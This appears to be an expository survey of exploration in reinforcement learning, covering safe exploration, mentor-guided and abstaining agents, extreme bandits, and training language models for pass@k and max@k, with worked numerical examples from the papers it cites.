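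Outside knowledge can also be a rough model of the environment. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026), the model gives a set of possible next states for every state and action, and this set always includes the true next state. A feasible zone is a collection of state-action pairs that the agent can keep to forever without breaking a safety limit, whichever of the possible next states occur. A car 10 metres from a wall may be in the zone at walking pace but not at motorway speed, when it can no longer stop in time.

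Their algorithm, SEE, finds the largest feasible zone under the current model and tries everything inside it. It then uses the results to rule out some of the next states that the model allowed outside the zone, assuming that the next state changes by at most a constant L times the change in the state and action. Having fewer possible next states makes a larger zone feasible, and SEE repeats these steps until neither the zone nor the model changes. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can't grow unless data from inside it provide information about what lies outside. Ruling out every impossible next state is NP-hard, so in practice SEE removes only those it can exclude by comparing pairs of actions.

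In simulations, SEE explored 100% of the truly safe zone for an object moving along a line, 96% for a unicycle and 52% for a pendulum, without breaking a safety limit. But the results depended heavily on L. For the moving object, the true value was 1.73:

| Assumed L | Share of the safe zone explored |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 0.8% |

An overestimate of 16% was enough to stop exploration almost completely. The agent also needed to start out knowing exactly how the object behaved near its resting point. Without that knowledge, it explored only 0.04% of the safe zone.

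Too low a value of L is worse, because SEE may then rule out what will actually happen. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the results are reasonable, without going below the true value. But the agent has no access to the true value, and a larger zone looks like success even if it is unsafe. They also note that model errors do no harm if they make actions look more dangerous than they are.

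### Asking a mentor

An agent needs much less of this knowledge if a person who already knows the dangers can guide it. Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that never explores by itself. At each step, it either lets a mentor choose the action or takes the action it believes is best. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose. Because it has only a finite amount to learn, this probability shrinks to zero. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor.

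In a 10 × 10 grid world, an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

The guarantee has a familiar limitation, because it compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current position. If Mentee falls into a trap, the mentor could do no better from there, so the guarantee still holds. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could destroy itself while doing what it believes is best.

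Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study the risk of catastrophe directly in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action carries some probability of catastrophe, but the agent never observes these probabilities. Plaut et al. prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in only a shrinking fraction of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds grows. This holds even if the mentor would never cause one and the risks change smoothly with the input.

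The proof divides the inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent can ask 1,000 questions over a million rounds. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections, where it is wrong about half the time. If smoothness limits the risk of a wrong action to an average of 1 in 40,000, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe in all rounds.

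The problem becomes solvable if the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn from examples. For example, if one action is right below some cutoff and the other is right above it, the agent can locate the cutoff quite precisely from a few answers. The agent must know in advance what kind of rule to expect. Given a new input, it predicts which action the mentor would choose and finds the most similar past input for which the mentor chose that action. If the two inputs are too different, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times. Learning the rule makes mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar inputs keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. The agent's total risk beyond the mentor's shrinks to zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

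The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and follows a separate path, so an agent in a trap no longer counts as successful. Both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T, but not by much. If n numbers describe each state, the bound on questions grows as

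T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that means about 32,000 questions for n = 1, 316,000 for n = 5 and 534,000 for n = 10.

The agent learns to imitate its mentor, so it may never discover good actions that the mentor doesn't take. Plaut and colleagues mention a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can eventually do better than its mentor. This result requires a finite number of states and a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

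An agent with a careless mentor learns the mentor's bad habits. It can also make its own mistakes if situations that look similar carry different risks. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray would normally call for the same treatment, but not if the danger rises sharply above 3 mm. The agent would handle the larger spot like the smaller one instead of asking the mentor.

### Declining to act

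When no mentor is available, the agent may still be able to do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that already has a policy for familiar situations. In each round, the agent sees an input and either follows this policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Following the policy gives an average reward of at most 1, but the result may be arbitrarily bad. The policy is known to be worthwhile for a typical input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input.

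Trying every option once, as UCB does, can be disastrous here. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the distance, and the distance exceeds R with probability 1/R for every R above 1. The expected distance is then infinite, so an agent that always follows its policy in the first round has infinite expected regret.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains whenever the distance is well above ln T, where T is the number of rounds. It divides the nearer inputs into small groups and follows the policy in each group until the data show that the average reward there is negative. For a million rounds, ln T is about 14, so with L = 1 no single trial can lose much more than 14 on average.

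The agent learns nothing about inputs beyond this limit, even if its policy would work perfectly there. In the example with infinite average distance, about 7% of inputs are that far away. If the policy would in fact have earned 1 on each of them, abstaining would lose about 72,000 over a million rounds. The algorithm's regret is at most of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (share of inputs beyond ln T),

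where n is the number of values that describe an input. With n = 1 and a million rounds, the first term alone is about 1.9 million, ignoring constants. An agent that always abstained would lose at most a million. The first term falls below T only after about 25 million rounds. No algorithm can achieve sublinear regret if all inputs are so far away that a single mistake could lose as much as T.

If the reward drops suddenly instead of gradually, even an input close to the typical one can be catastrophic. The agent must also know L or an upper bound on it. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no mistake in their model is permanent, because enough later rounds can make up for any finite loss, and they suggest traps as a subject for future work. Abstaining must be harmless too. A warehouse robot can usually stop and wait, but a car in the fast lane or a surgical robot halfway through an operation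 can't safely do nothing.

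## When only the best single result counts

An agent that abstains gives up possible gains to avoid rare disasters. When only the best result counts, the priorities are reversed, because a terrible attempt is no worse than a mediocre one. Someone who repeatedly runs a randomised search for a delivery route keeps only the shortest route found. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2026), which first appeared in 2014, gives the example of looking for the compromised machine in a network, which may be detectable from one huge burst of outgoing connections.

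In the extreme bandit, or max-k-armed bandit, the learner pulls arms as usual, but its score is the single highest reward it receives. Its extreme regret over T pulls is

(expected highest reward from always pulling the best arm) − (expected highest reward of the learner),

where the best arm is the one with the largest expected highest reward over T pulls.

### Missing the jackpot

Lottery, the machine that pays 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0.3, has the lowest mean of the three slot machines but the highest expected best over 100 pulls, 0.996. A learner that tries each machine five times and then keeps pulling the one with the highest average usually settles on gamble, which never pays more than 0.8. The learner's five pulls of lottery have only a 23% chance of producing a 1, so its expected best is about 0.845 and its extreme regret is about 0.15. Further pulls of gamble do not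 reduce this regret.

The mistake matters less in a long run. Over 10,000 rounds, UCB may pull the lottery arm around 370 times to check that its mean is low, and it would almost certainly hit the jackpot in those pulls. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky, 2021) points out that when rewards have an upper limit, any learner that keeps trying every arm will eventually have no extreme regret. Most of the theory therefore concerns rewards without a limit, where a better result is always possible.

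### Why tails matter more than means

Suppose one arm gives a reward above x with probability 1/x^1.5, for x of at least 1, and another does so with probability 4/x², for x of at least 2. Their mean rewards are 3 and 4, so a learner that maximizes average reward chooses the second. But the first arm's chance of exceeding x falls more slowly as x grows. Over 100 pulls, the expected highest reward is about 58 for the first arm and 35 for the second. Over 10,000 pulls, it is about 1,243 for the first and 354 for the second.

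In general, if an arm pays more than x with a probability of about C/x^α for large x, its expected best over T pulls is about

(CT)^(1/α) · Γ(1 − 1/α),

where α is greater than 1 and Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The arm with the smallest α eventually wins, whatever its mean. The learner therefore has to compare the arms' tails, about which most of its observations say little.

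Without assumptions about the tails, no learner can guarantee vanishing extreme regret for every set of payoff distributions with no upper limit. *Max K-armed bandit* (Achab, Clémençon and colleagues, 2017) attributes the proof to a 2016 paper by Nishihara and colleagues. A simple example suggests why. Suppose nine of ten machines always pay 1, and the tenth also pays 1 except for a one-in-a-million chance on each pull of paying a million. Pulling only the tenth machine for 10,000 rounds gives almost a 1% chance of the prize and an expected best payoff of about 10,000. A learner that doesn't know which machine is special can't tell them apart until it wins the prize, and by then the information is useless because a second prize wouldn't raise its best payoff. Averaged over the ten possible positions of the special machine, its expected best payoff is only about 1,000. In an ordinary bandit,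 by contrast, a learner that finds a good arm can profit from it for the rest of the run.

### Estimating a tail or comparing maxima

Carpentier and Valko's algorithm, ExtremeHunter, assumes that tails have approximately the form C/x^α. To estimate α, it counts how many of an arm's rewards exceed a high threshold and how many exceed a threshold e ≈ 2.72 times as high. If 100 rewards pass the first and 22 pass the second, the estimate is ln(100/22), or about 1.5. It then calculates each arm's expected best reward using the heaviest tail consistent with the data, and pulls the arm with the highest value. This is optimism again, but small errors in the tail estimate now have large effects. Over 10,000 pulls, adding 0.1 to 1/α multiplies the expected best reward by at least 2.5.

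ExtremeHunter's extreme regret becomes negligible compared with the best arm's expected maximum. However, the learner must know a lower limit on how quickly the tails settle into this form, and Carpentier and Valko cite a proof that the learner can't infer this limit from data. Achab and colleagues showed that a much simpler method has the same guarantee. It pulls every arm equally often for a short period, whose length grows only as a power of log T, and then commits to one.

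They also reduce the problem to an ordinary bandit. The learner replaces every reward below a high threshold with zero and compares the resulting means. For the two arms above, a threshold of 10 gives means of 0.95 and 0.80, so the first arm now has the higher mean. With a threshold of 5, the second arm's mean would still be higher. Choosing the threshold correctly requires some knowledge of how much the tails differ.

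Max-Median, from Bhatt and colleagues, compares the arms' high rewards without estimating α. Comparing the highest reward of each arm would favour arms that the learner has pulled more often, so Max-Median uses a lower-ranked reward for those arms. If it has pulled one arm 50 times and another 1,000 times, it compares the highest reward of the first with the 20th highest of the second. It usually pulls the arm that does best in this comparison, but in a shrinking fraction of rounds it picks an arm at random. For Pareto-like tails such as those above, the ratio of its expected highest reward to that of always pulling the best arm approaches 1. For tails that fall exponentially, the difference between the two approaches 0.

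Even when both arms are pulled equally often, a single lucky reward can decide which has the higher maximum. After 1,000 pulls of each arm, the second has the higher maximum about 29% of the time, and after a million pulls of each, about 4% of the time. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann, 2022) solves this with QoMax, the "quantile of maxima". QoMax divides each arm's rewards into batches, finds the highest reward in each batch, and compares the arms by the median of these maxima. With a million pulls of each arm split into 1,000 batches of 1,000, the chance of choosing the wrong arm is less than one in a quadrillion, because about half the batches would have to be misleading.

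QoMax relies on the weak assumption that, above some threshold, the best arm is more likely than any other to exceed any given value, by at least a fixed factor greater than 1. If a learner explores with QoMax and then commits, its extreme regret shrinks to zero, provided that the best arm's expected maximum grows at a reasonable rate. But the threshold can be very high. Baudry and colleagues recommend batches of ln T pulls, or about 9 for T = 10,000. With batches that small, the median ranks the second arm higher, although the first is clearly better over 10,000 pulls. Ranking these two arms correctly takes batches of at least 44 pulls, and ln T doesn't reach 44 until T is about 10^19. Replacing the median with the 90th percentile, which is closer to the extremes, would give the right ranking even with batches of 9, though only narrowly.

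### Training for one success in k attempts

A language model can also make many attempts at a task. It may write eight programs, and if automatic tests identify one that works, the other seven don't matter. In reinforcement learning for such tasks, the model is the policy, each answer is an episode, and a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If the model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

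pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A training step that raises p by a small amount raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. This is because each of the k attempts affects the result only if the other k − 1 fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 8, this factor is about 3.8 at p = 0.1, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and less than a millionth at p = 0.9. Training for pass@8 therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves, with almost no weight on those it usually solves.

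For any one problem, training for pass@k and training for pass@1 push the model in the same direction, because both scores rise with p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two objectives can still conflict across problems. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a step that helps with one can harm another. Suppose a step raises p from 0.10 to 0.15 on a hard problem but lowers it from 0.90 to 0.80 on an easy one. Average pass@1 falls from 50% to 47.5%, while average pass@8 rises from about 78% to 86%, because at least one of eight attempts at the easy problem still almost always succeeds.

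Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model for mathematics, to maximise pass@8. Averaged over five training runs, pass@8 on 500 test problems from the MATH benchmark rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, but pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The training directions for pass@8 and pass@1 were almost unrelated at the start and increasingly opposed later, as the theory predicts.

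In a set of 656 problems, 29 hard ones were enough to make the pass@k direction for another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, conflict with pass@1. Barakat and colleagues had left out problems of medium difficulty, which probably exaggerated the contrast. Accepting a lower pass@1 for a higher pass@k may still be reasonable when a reliable checker can pick out the correct answer, but it is bad for a user who sees only the first answer.

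### Continuous scores

Many searches score results on a scale, such as a program's speed or a design's strength, instead of marking them right or wrong. The criterion for these searches is max@k, the expected highest score among k attempts.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) works out how much credit each attempt should receive. Suppose k = 2 and three attempts score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. For each attempt, the method takes the average best score of the pairs that include it and subtracts the average best score of the pairs that don't. The first attempt gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the other two each get 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

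| Attempt's score | Pairs that include it | Pairs that exclude it | Credit for max@2 | Credit for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.40 | +0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.20 | −0.50 |

The last column compares each score with the average of the other two, as ordinary training might. Under max@2, a risky attempt that scores very badly receives the same penalty as a decent one, so training pushes the model less towards safe attempts. Risk-seeking entropic criteria also favour high outcomes, but they don't compare attempts with one another.

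An earlier method for pass@k and max@k, PKPO by Walder and Karkhanis, credits each attempt only with the amount by which it beats the best of k − 1 others. This credit is never negative. The resulting training steps go in the right direction on average but are noisier. At the end of training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an approximate measure of this noise was 77.4% lower with the new method, MaxPO, than with PKPO. Across five mathematics benchmarks, MaxPO improved average pass@256 by 2.4% on that model and by 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ordinary training with GRPO, a widely used algorithm, remained competitive when the model had only a few attempts.

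In all the language-model tests by Takashiro and colleagues, answers were either right or wrong, so the tests give little direct evidence about searches for one outstanding program or design, where scores vary continuously and the highest possible score may be unknown.

### A better way to improve pass@k

Training for pass@16 may not be the best way to achieve a high pass@16. The objective's weight on a problem falls to 0.08 once the model solves it in 30% of attempts, so training does little to further improve the model on that problem.

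*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2026) instead maximises the average logarithm of p. An increase from 0.01 to 0.02 then counts as much as one from 0.5 to 1. The resulting training direction is a mixture of all the pass@k directions:

pass@1 + (1/2) pass@2 + (1/3) pass@3 + …

N attempts per problem are too few to estimate terms far beyond k = N, so the method, MaxRL, stops at k = N. It requires only a small change to ordinary training, which adds up the training signals from successful attempts and divides by the number of attempts. MaxRL divides by the number of successes instead. If only one attempt in 128 succeeds, it has 128 times as much influence as it would in ordinary training.

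The table compares how strongly each method weights an improvement in p. GRPO's weights come from dividing each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same problem.

| Success rate p | pass@1 | pass@8 | GRPO | MaxRL, 8 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.0000008 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

MaxRL gives rarely solved problems nearly the same weight as pass@8 does, but still gives some weight to problems solved more often. Tajwar and colleagues compared it with PKPO trained for pass@16. One test used SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The other trained a model with three million parameters to navigate 17 × 17 mazes.

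| Test | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | PKPO, trained for pass@16 | 30.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K | MaxRL | 33.2% | 60.3% |
| Mazes | PKPO, trained for pass@16 | 74.5% | 76.7% |
| Mazes | MaxRL | 84.4% | 92.2% |

MaxRL did better than PKPO at pass@16, the measure PKPO is designed to maximise. In the mazes, PKPO's model gained only about two percentage points from 15 extra attempts, so it was probably repeating much the same route. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two objectives from the effects of the methods used to estimate them. Some of PKPO's disadvantage may come from the noise that Takashiro and colleagues found, and a less noisy way of estimating the same objective might do better at pass@16.

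MaxRL was compared with GRPO on four harder mathematics benchmarks, using the larger Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's pass@1, and its pass@k was higher than that of both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight cases. With a perfect checker, MaxRL needed up to about 20 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same success rate. GRPO often lowered pass@k for large k, because it made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve and less likely to find rare solutions to others.

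### When every attempt fails

None of these objectives can help with a problem on which every attempt fails, because there is no success to reinforce. If p is 0.0001, fewer than one in a thousand batches of eight attempts contains a success, so weighting a success by nearly 8 makes little difference.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The model solved no more of them when trained for pass@k than with ordinary training, and larger values of k gave worse results. Rewarding randomness in word choice didn't help either, and made the output increasingly chaotic. Adding easier problems sped up progress at first but reduced the number of problems solved in the end, because improvement on the easy problems interfered with progress on the hard ones.

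Their method, POPE, shows the model the beginning of a human-written solution. It uses the shortest beginning from which the model can reach a correct answer at least once, and trains on equal numbers of problems with and without this help. This is like starting a learner partway along the combination lock, where the reward is easier to reach. The model still has to generate the rest of the solution itself, and what it learns by doing so carries over to the full problem.

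With 16 attempts per problem, POPE solved 10% more of the hard training problems than standard training. On competition benchmarks, pass@1 rose from 48% for the original model to up to 58%, and pass@16 rose from 77% to 83%. The benefit carried over best to attempts without the given steps when the model could go back over those steps during training. Telling it not to repeat them improved its results with help but worsened its results without help. The method also needs an existing solution, so it can't be used directly to find an answer that nobody knows.

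### Variety without an exploration bonus

Scoring an agent on the best of several attempts can make it vary its actions even if nothing else rewards exploration. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, give an example with two arms. One arm is worth 1 and the other 0, and there is a 75% chance that the first arm is the good one. With one try, the agent should always pick the first arm, for an expected value of 0.75. With two tries, picking the same arm again adds nothing. If the agent chooses each try independently, it should pick the first arm 75% of the time, which raises the expected best result to 0.81. With five tries, it should pick the first arm about 57% of the time, and the expected best result rises to 0.97.

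Their objective, ReMax, is the expected best of M such tries, averaged over the agent's uncertainty about what each action is worth. If the agent knows the values, it has no incentive to vary its actions, and always choosing the best one is optimal. Even then, a learner trained on ReMax takes longer to settle on that action, because once it usually picks the right action, another try rarely improves the result and the training signal becomes weak.

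In most environments, an agent can't go back and try a different action from the same state. The practical algorithm, RePPO, therefore compares the estimated values of the available actions. It reinforces an action according to how much its result is expected to exceed the best of M − 1 other choices. The formula also works when M isn't a whole number.

Nishimori and colleagues compared RePPO with PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, with and without an entropy bonus, which directly rewards random choices. In four simplified Atari games, RePPO had the best overall scores of the PPO-based methods, with M between 1.2 and 1.4. In Craftax, a larger game of exploration and survival, the results were closer:

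| Method in Craftax | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 9.31% |
| PPO, entropy bonus | 11.85% |
| RePPO, M = 1.2 | 11.87% |
| RePPO, M = 1.4 | 10.79% |

In Craftax, RePPO thus did not clearly improve on the bonus it replaced, and M still needed tuning, as a bonus does. The best values of M were barely above one attempt, and performance in the Atari games was worse with M = 2 or 3. This suggests that the gain came mostly from slowing the loss of randomness rather than from planning for several attempts.

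An agent can vary its actions without learning much from them. Suppose exactly one of ten approaches solves a problem, and the agent doesn't know which. Ten independent random attempts have a 65% chance of finding it, while an agent that never repeats a failed approach is certain to find it in ten attempts. Pass@k and ReMax score independent attempts, so they reward search in which no attempt uses another's result. Conversely, a learner in an extreme bandit may have to pull the same arm hundreds of times to learn how heavy the tail of its reward distribution is.

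ReMax can in principle reward both, because it averages over the agent's uncertainty. In simple bandits where the agent updated its beliefs after every pull, ReMax's regret was comparable to UCB's. But RePPO has no explicit measure of uncertainty and relies instead on fluctuations in its value estimates during training. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour in the games looked more like random variation than deliberate information gathering. They suggest adding an explicit uncertainty measure, for example by training several value networks, as in ORAC.
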